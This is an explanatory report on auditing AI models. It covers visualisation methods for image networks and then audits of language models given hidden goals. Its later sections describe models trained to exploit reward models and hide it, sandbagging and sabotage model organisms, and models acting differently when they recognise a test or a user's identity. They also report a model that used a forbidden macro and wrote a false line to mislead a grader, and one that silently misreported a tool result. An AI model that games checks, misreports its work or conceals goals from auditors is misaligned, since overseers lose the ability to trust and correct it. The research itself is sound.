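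This test needs only black-box access. An auditor who already suspects that a classifier relies on a tag can check by sending edited pictures to an online service, without making a heatmap. White-box access helps mainly with finding cues that nobody has thought of, but heatmaps are least reliable for that task. Generated pairs of images can reveal a wider range of cues than heatmaps, including tints and textures, but someone still has to look at the pairs and describe the difference.

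A negative result is harder to interpret. If erasing the tag changes nothing, the classifier may ignore the tag or may have a second cue that is enough by itself, as with the positive patient whose score stayed near 99% after the marker swap. Editing can also produce pictures unlike any the classifier has seen, just as changing one input in Rotterdam produced people who could not exist. Auditors can reduce both problems by testing cues together as well as separately, and by comparing edited pictures with real ones that have or lack the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues made this comparison for the tag and found that the older classifier detected a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs that had one.

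## Pictures of what an image network has learned

Unlike a heatmap, which concerns a single decision, feature visualisation shows what a chosen part of a network responds to in general. It does this by generating an image that strongly activates that part. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) arranged many such images on a map of an image classifier. They guessed from the map that the classifier would label a photograph of a grey whale "great white shark" if a baseball were pasted into it, and it did.

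### From noise to a picture

In an image network, each unit acts as a small detector that the network applies at many overlapping positions in a picture. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes how to find out what a unit detects. A program starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network and records the unit's activation. It then calculates the activation's gradient for each pixel, adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for the image x that maximises

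a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step the program replaces x with

x + η × gradient of (a(x) − λR(x))

where η is a small step size.

Suppose a unit has only two input pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its activation is 3 × left − 2 × right. Both pixels start at 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. The gradient is 3 for the left pixel and −2 for the right. With no penalty and a step size of 0.1, the program brightens the left pixel to 0.8 and darkens the right one to 0.3, which raises the activation to 1.8. The program ends with a white left pixel, a black right pixel and an activation of 3. The picture shows that the unit detects edges that are bright on the left.

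A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Without gradients, the program would have to change each number separately at every step to learn which way to move it. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which gives the directions for all the numbers. The auditor therefore needs white-box access, or an interface that allows the same calculations.

Without a penalty, the result is mostly noise, with fine patterns that excite the unit but don't occur in photographs. One common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If it is 2 × (left − right)² in the two-pixel example, the best picture is a white pixel beside a mid-grey one, and the activation falls from 3 to 2 because the penalty has softened the edge that the unit detects. Researchers can also shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive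 these changes remain. A third method requires the image to come from a generator trained on real photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which details came from the network and which from the generator.

The photographs that excite a unit most are simpler to collect than generated images, but they may not show whether the unit detects dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the eyes nearly always appear in faces. A generated image might contain only eyes. A single generated image can also mislead. One unit in *Feature Visualization* seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also excited the unit.

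### Building the atlas

Units rarely act alone, so a picture of each one gives a poor overview of a network, much as a list of letters gives a poor idea of a language. Carter and colleagues wanted to show the combinations that actually occur. They studied InceptionV1, a classifier that won a well-known image recognition contest in 2014, and built an atlas for each of several layers in five steps:

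1. Run a million randomly chosen training photographs through the network. For each one, record the activations of all the layer's units at one random position, which gives a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Use a program such as UMAP or t-SNE to turn each list into a point on a plane, with similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the lists in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each average.
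5. Label each cell with the class, such as "starfish", that it most supports.

For the fourth step, let v be a cell's average and h the activations that the generated image produces. The program maximises

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The dot product h · v is large when the same units are strongly active in both lists. The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and smaller otherwise, so it lowers the score of images that activate only some of the right units. A higher n makes the proportions matter more.

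For the labels, the researchers multiplied each activation by the gradient of a class's score, as gradient × input does with pixels, and summed the results. This method is exact for the last layer before the output and approximate for earlier ones.

In the atlas of a middle layer, one corner shows animal heads. Below them are fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and water. Other areas show printed text, people and fruit. Some cells that show only water support classes such as "starfish" and "sea lion", which suggests that the network uses the background to recognise the animal. The pictures of people vary little in skin colour, and Carter and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training photographs. An auditor could treat that as a reason to measure error rates by skin type, which the pictures do not show.

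### The baseball and the whale

To find out how the network distinguishes similar classes, Carter and colleagues made a smaller map for each pair. The more an image supported one class over the other, the further they placed it towards that class's side. On the map for grey whales and great white sharks, one image on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, and it supported "baseball" more than any other class.

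To test a prediction based on this, the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball larger, the label changed to "baseball".

A map of snorkellers and scuba divers led to a similar discovery. An image on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic that also counted as evidence for "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used the same detector for air tanks and locomotives. On a third map, noodles appeared on the "wok" side rather than the "frying pan" side, but pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan had a weaker effect.

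The researchers then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two in five photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each. They also pasted in patches of random noise as a control.

The pasting test is good evidence that a baseball can push this network towards "shark". It is weaker evidence that the stitching is responsible, since the network might be responding to the ball's shape or whiteness. An auditor could test this by pasting in a plain white ball. The test also doesn't show how often the association causes mistakes in practice, because few photographs of whales contain baseballs. Carter and colleagues note that many comparisons reveal no such patch, that they tested only one model, and that a more systematic search would probably work better. Still, they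 found these patches by looking at the map, without knowing beforehand what to look for.

### Units with several meanings

Some units respond to things with nothing obvious in common, unlike baseball stitching and a shark's mouth, which look somewhat alike. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The generated images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no feature that all three share. The researchers think such units arise because the network spreads each feature over several units, which lets it represent more features than it has units.

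A unit can respond to several different things, so a picture of a cat's face doesn't show that the unit detects only cats. The problem gets worse when an auditor traces a decision through the network. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them may represent any of 25 connections. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to split activations into components that are easier to interpret.

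Stronger claims about a unit require other evidence. Olah and colleagues used seven kinds of evidence to study units that seemed to detect curves. Their methods included generating images, collecting photographs, drawing artificial curves, rotating pictures to see when a unit stopped responding, and examining the weights leading into and out of it. They also built a similar curve detector by setting weights by hand. They concluded that the units do detect curves, but could not fully rule out that something else occasionally activates them too.

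### Choices behind the map

An atlas can miss things that a layer responds to, because what it shows depends heavily on how its makers sampled, arranged and averaged the activations. Suppose a copyright tag appears in 200 of the million photographs and covers 2 of the 200 positions in each. The researchers record only one random position per photograph, so they can expect about two activations from the tag in the whole sample. If both fall in a cell with 998 others, and a unit has an activation of 50 for the tag and 0 otherwise, the unit's average in that cell is 0.1. The image generated from the cell will almost certainly not show a tag, even if the classifier relies on the tag whenever it appears.

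Averaging can also create combinations that never occur. If half the activations in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), and the image will combine two features that no photograph combined. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong grid size can hide important features.

The layout also depends on the program and its settings. UMAP and t-SNE are both reasonable choices, but they can give different maps because neither can preserve all the distances between lists of 512 numbers on a flat page. Carter and colleagues could trace paths across the map, for instance from one person to a crowd, but did not know whether these paths were smooth in the original activations. They also tried grouping the activations without a map, but preferred the map partly because its images looked better and were easier to interpret. An auditor also cannot compare the atlases of two versions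 of a model, since similar features may appear in different places.

### Networks built to mislead

A developer could deliberately make such pictures wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues changed a network so that its visualisations showed whatever the researchers chose, while its behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same.

Their first method replaces a unit with a small circuit. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualisation. The circuit works roughly like this, with k a very large number:

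B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The auditor examines A. The table gives invented activations for three inputs, with k = 1,000.

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated image of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Unit A responds to feathers in photographs but not to doughnuts. During feature visualisation, only unit D affects A, so the program draws a doughnut. The classifier can easily tell visualisations from photographs, because a visualisation starts as noise and never looks much like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time on new images. The researchers gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a false picture in this way, and the network's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.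 In another version, the units' pictures showed the Mona Lisa.

The second method needs no classifier. Generated images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest level any photograph produces. When they did this in a different network, all 512 units in one layer produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

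These networks work like the Volkswagen software that recognised an emissions test, except that the deception is built into the model. An auditor with white-box access can still be fooled if they only make pictures. The auditor could also test the units with photographs, which would reveal that A ignores doughnuts, or search the network for unexplained parts. Geirhos and colleagues caution that other researchers have found ways to manipulate the selection of photographs too.

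They do not know whether any company would do this, but they also found a problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. If a generated picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated pictures scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

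Some difference in how the early layers process feature visualisations and photographs is harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have different textures from a photograph and still show the right shape. A difference in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, is harder to dismiss. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs. The visualisations can still show what can excite a unit, though an ordinary photograph may excite it in another way.

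They also proved that this problem has no general solution. Feature visualisation tries to find the inputs where a function is highest and lowest, and these reveal little about its values elsewhere. Suppose two units both have an activation of 10 for one picture and 0 for another, but for a third picture the first unit has 0 and the second has 10. Someone who knows only the first two pictures can't distinguish the units. The best guess for the third picture is 5, which is wrong by half the range for either unit. The result holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler kinds of function. It concerns the worst case, however, so the pictures may still often be useful in practice.

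Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a model but not to confirm a claim about it. They consider it unreliable for an auditor who did not train the model.

### Whether the pictures help people predict

If a picture explains a unit, a person who has seen it should be able to predict what else will excite the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people either generated images or real photographs, some that excited a unit strongly and others that excited it least. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. They were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster with real photographs, and experts did no better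 than other people.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether generated images help people separate causes from things that merely occur together, an advantage that defenders of these images could claim. People saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and judged which would excite the unit more. Generated images helped a little, but no more than photographs or other aids. People were right about 67% of the time with generated images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, and 60% with no reference images.

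Both experiments used InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on nine networks with more than 1,900 people. Photographs helped more than generated images for every network, and the newer networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The test had used the photographs that excited each unit most and least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme ones for two of the networks, people who had seen generated images did little better than guessing. This is a serious weakness for auditors, who are usually interested in ordinary inputs.

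Even the earlier scores were probably too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the photographs that excited a unit most with uninformative ones from the middle of the ranking. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another because they could still rule out one answer by comparing it with the photographs that excited the unit least.

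Colin and colleagues designed two tests without this shortcut. People saw a generated image, nine photographs and their heatmaps for one feature, then either clicked where the feature would appear in a new photograph or described it in words. The researchers compared six newer networks, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, a network trained only to classify labelled images scored 86, while four general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking test, so an auditor's feeling of having understood a picture is poor evidence that they have. Because people saw all three aids together, the study doesn't show how much the generated images contributed.

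### Newer pictures and maps

Older visualisation methods often produce repetitive patterns on modern networks. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real photographs, rather than trying to make a unit's activation as high as possible. For one common network, a separate model recognised the intended class in 67% of their pictures, 13% of those made by a leading older method and 69% of real photographs. Their pictures also did best in a study of 58 people.

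Much of that study measured how well the pictures matched a class name or a set of photographs, which doesn't show what the network uses. The program takes its reference photographs from the class itself, so we would expect the results to resemble the class. Görgün and colleagues do try to remove irrelevant details from pictures of inner units by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit.

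Researchers still disagree about how to make images look natural without adding something that isn't in the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside bias. It also criticises recent methods that search for a text prompt and give it to an image generator, because information is lost between the prompt and the picture. It proposes EnergyDPS to avoid this loss. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualisation to image generators themselves. Its program starts from a picture already steered towards the chosen feature instead of from noise.

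*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) comes with an interactive map of 32,000 concepts extracted from DINOv2. Each concept has its own point rather than being averaged with its neighbours, so users can examine it individually. They can also see which concepts often occur together. The map still uses UMAP to place the points, and according to the paper, users should be cautious about interpreting its large-scale clusters.

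## A language model with a planted goal: auditing the internals

An auditor of a language model can read its inputs and outputs, since both are text, but the activations in between are long lists of numbers. To test whether studying those numbers reveals flaws that the text doesn't show, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to pursue a hidden goal, then had four teams try to identify the goal in what they called an auditing game. Three teams found it.

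### Training a model to exploit its scorer

Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It stands in for human judgement, much as cost stood in for health in the hospital score. If the reward model overrates answers that end with a film recommendation, the chat model will learn to recommend films.

The planted goal was to do whatever reward models overrate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who later reused the model, describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model's makers further trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on text that included fake documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate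 in recipes, but others could cause harm, such as a dislike of answers that advise seeing a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Holding back the other five preferences made it possible to check whether the model had learned to please reward models or had only picked up 47 habits. It would have reason to show them only if it had learned the general goal. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and also held back five preferences. Their model came to act on those too.

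Under one of the 52 preferences, reward models give very low scores to answers that admit flaws in this kind of training, so hiding the goal also helped the model achieve it. Before the replication's concealment training, when a user asked the model why it wrote odds beside a percentage, it attributed the format to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. After the training, it called the format a helpful way to express probabilities. An automated interrogator that had often gotten the model to confess now almost never did, even when the researchers told the interrogator what the model was hiding.

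### What the successful teams had

The three teams that found the goal could search samples of the training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on the data. The data nearly contained the answer, because a search for "reward model" was likely to turn up the Oxford study. Searching the training data is outside-the-box access, as defined earlier, and it would have worked without examining any of the model's activations.

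Queries could also reveal the goal, but only unusual ones. A chat model learns to hide things when it writes as the assistant, so an auditor can make it write something else. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original researchers had the model write the user's next message, and 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward model biases. When the model instead continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. At 1.2%, an auditor who draws 100 samples has about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing text, but still has to recognise it. Both methods failed almost completely on the replication, so their success depends on how thoroughly the concealment was trained.

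Four teams are too few to separate the value of internals from the value of data. Later experiments did this, most of them with AI systems as auditors.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 showed, a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few components, in the hope that each has only one meaning. Let h be the activations at one point in a text. An encoder computes a strength for every component, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

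f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here f is the list of strengths, and each column of W₂ is the pattern of activations that one component stands for. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity small, on average, over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activations match the originals. The second makes every active component costly, so most strengths end up at zero. (Researchers usually keep each pattern at a fixed length, since otherwise the program could avoid the cost by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the patterns.)

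Suppose h is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, the constants are zero and there are three components, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two components rebuild h exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. A strength of 5 on the third component alone also rebuilds h exactly, but with a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training favours this second solution. An encoder with the weights (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) would produce it, because its three sums are −1, −0.5 and 5, and the max function turns the negative ones into zeros.

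Training a sparse autoencoder does not label its components. To name one, a person or another language model looks at the texts where it is most active and works out what they share. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with a public sparse autoencoder for Llama. They ran their model on many prompts, added up each component's strength at the point where the assistant's answer begins, and examined the top 20. Component 30277 was active where the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits have little in common except that all were on the list of planted habits. The component was also active on mentions of the Oxford study in the training documents, which suggests that the model had linked its habits to the documents' claims about reward models.

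### Doubts about the components

Before the goal was planted, Llama's component 30277 was active mainly on chemistry terms and other technical text, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who didn't know about the planted goal might have labelled the component "technical writing" and not looked further. Sheshadri and colleagues knew about the goal, and they are unsure whether the component would have helped a team that didn't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since components are named only after training and a label that fits one set of texts may fail on another.

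A sparse autoencoder can also lack the component an auditor needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors in an earlier study won the auditing game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on other text. They suggest that the successful autoencoder may have been just a roundabout way to search the training data. When they trained their own on generic text, auditors using it found a component for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model bias.

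Component 30277 is a partial answer to this, since it came from a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study by an individual researcher, offers some further support. After correcting for the number of components tested, the researcher found 43 whose activity differed between answers that concealed the goal and answers that confessed it. But some reflected ordinary patterns of language that the original model already had, and the difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations. This comparison also requires examples of both concealment and confession, which nobody has for an unknown flaw.

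### AI systems as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced human auditors with an agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to try next. It could chat with the target model, search its training data and examine its components. It won the original game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

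If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, five runs would include at least one success about half the time. But the right report must still be picked out from the wrong ones, so combining runs helps less than that figure suggests. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated its results. They found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning.

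They built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. Seven of ten planted behaviours showed up in those conversations, but a person had to review many transcripts to find them.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

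One planted goal is a narrow basis for judging auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, quietly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions directly.

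An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and most added one other tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0 |
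| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6 |
| The same three methods without a helper | Black-box | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9 |
| Shifting activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 |

The best tools needed only queries to the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On the easiest targets, models whose goals were planted with documents and that had the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised success on average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

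The winning margin should be discounted somewhat, because it depended on how the models were trained. Continuing raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it reached 86.6% with the milder concealment training. A model trained on documents about its own flaw will tend to produce more of them when asked to continue a document. The gains were modest for models trained on conversations and largely disappeared with the stronger concealment training. On those models, the hardest targets, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The term "black-box" also fits these tools only loosely, because many commercial chat services don't let customers have the model continue raw text or write the start of its answer themselves.

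The success rates also depend on how well the agent used each tool. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with two of the query tools. The sparse autoencoder helped because it showed components about regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. On the models that faked programming solutions, it showed components about the format of programming tests, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A defender of internal methods can fairly argue that a better auditor would have learned more from the same evidence. An auditor with one guess instead of ten would presumably have done worse with every tool.

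No white-box tool detected the model's favouritism towards people who worked at Anthropic. The model gave them only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. When the helper tool had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

### Describing activations in words

Newer tools translate activations directly into English. An activation oracle, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines it, is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor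 R, sees only the text and tries to reproduce h. Training rewards the pair for keeping this error small:

error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

To score the result, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 70% of the variation. The NLAs they evaluated explained 60% to 80%.

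This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic returned to the model with the planted goal. The company trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only and gave them to an auditing agent. The table shows the agent's success rates without training data alongside the earlier results.

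| Auditor | Access to training data | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, 2025 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| One human team, 2025 | No | 0 of 1 |
| Single agent, 2025 | Yes | 13% |
| Many agents combined, 2025 | Yes | 42% |
| Agent with an NLA, 2026 | No | 12% to 15% |
| Agent without an NLA, 2026 | No | Under 3% |

The 2025 and 2026 agents used different models and different grading, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Those rows are the clearest evidence that internals can reveal this goal without access to the training data. The agent typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found text that labelled the habit a known reward model bias. The NLA didn't help the agent find more of the habits themselves. When the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, it did well with the search alone, and adding the NLA didn't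 improve its results.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already carried traces of the Oxford study. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was given. This may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden goal, but it is a problem for one who wants to know what the model was computing at a particular moment. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never reward models.

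NLAs also produce fabricated claims. For example, the output for a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were correct more often than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were also more likely to be correct. Anthropic therefore advises reading for themes and checking findings by other methods.

Two experiments give evidence against the common objection that a verbaliser may simply guess the text the model has just read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word but never state it. The prompts did not contain the word, yet it appeared in the NLA's texts at 14% to 27% of positions. The second experiment, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is stronger evidence. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while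 a hidden instruction offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

An auditor may still do as well by reading the transcript. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a small model guess facts about writers, such as their native language. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the writers' own words. But given only the text, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than the small model. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other internal methods were no better than a transcript at predicting whether editing a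 prompt would change a model's behaviour. Training NLAs for longer made some auditing results worse even as the reconstructions improved, probably because a text can help rebuild an activation without containing what an auditor needs.

### Inspection before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts described the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

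In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. References to deception appeared in the NLA's text only at the wrongly reported result, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Using a separate method that traces how components influence an answer, they confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

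In a more worrying case from the Mythos Preview audit, the model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. The NLA's text described the line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's visible output mentioned no grader. Bazzani and Mossing describe similar findings about graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

Most routine auditing still relies on conversations with the model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models and got all five right.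 The automated reports and scores alone exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured it.

These saboteurs had no training in evading an audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested a harder case, models that deliberately perform below their ability. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and classifiers that read activations. According to the researchers' summary, the team was more than 90% confident that each of three honest models was underperforming, and it called one of the actual underperformers "the only model that should be deployed." That model had closely imitated a weaker one. Taylor and colleagues thought the classifiers were more promising than queries but could also be fooled. Sparse autoencoders looked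 useful too, but only after the team knew the answers. One team and ten models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can recognise on its own that it is being tested, whereas a dishonest face analysis company would need special software to recognise an auditor. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters to auditors when it changes the model's behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher described experiments that weakened the components of a Claude Sonnet model linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, though the speaker said that questions about cause and effect remained.

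Auditors can easily count the cases where a model writes that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases where a model suspects a test but doesn't write it. They sampled 50 points in each answer and flagged the answer if the NLA's text referred to a test at any of them. They flagged 16% of answers in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude's chat service. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate.

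These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how often a model actually suspects it is being tested. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at only one point in a thousand, checking 50 points per answer would still flag about 5% of answers. The method can also miss cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method flagged fewer answers than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test.

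In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of a related ability, recognising who is asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's e-mail address in the text the model receives. The researchers gave Claude models the same questions under 280 identities, much as researchers in the résumé studies sent employers the same application under different names. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 invented ordinary Americans.

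Claude gave slightly different answers to well-known people in AI than to ordinary users. Its stated confidence that it would act as it had just predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower, and it marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effect was strongest for a few safety researchers. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence was 5 points lower, almost eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Invented colleagues at the same organisations produced smaller effects in the same direction, so both the name and the employer seem to matter.

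Of 24 models from six families, 22 expressed lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so less than 2% of the time, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the newer models, at 63%. An auditor who reads only a model's reasoning is therefore likely to miss the effect in many recent models.

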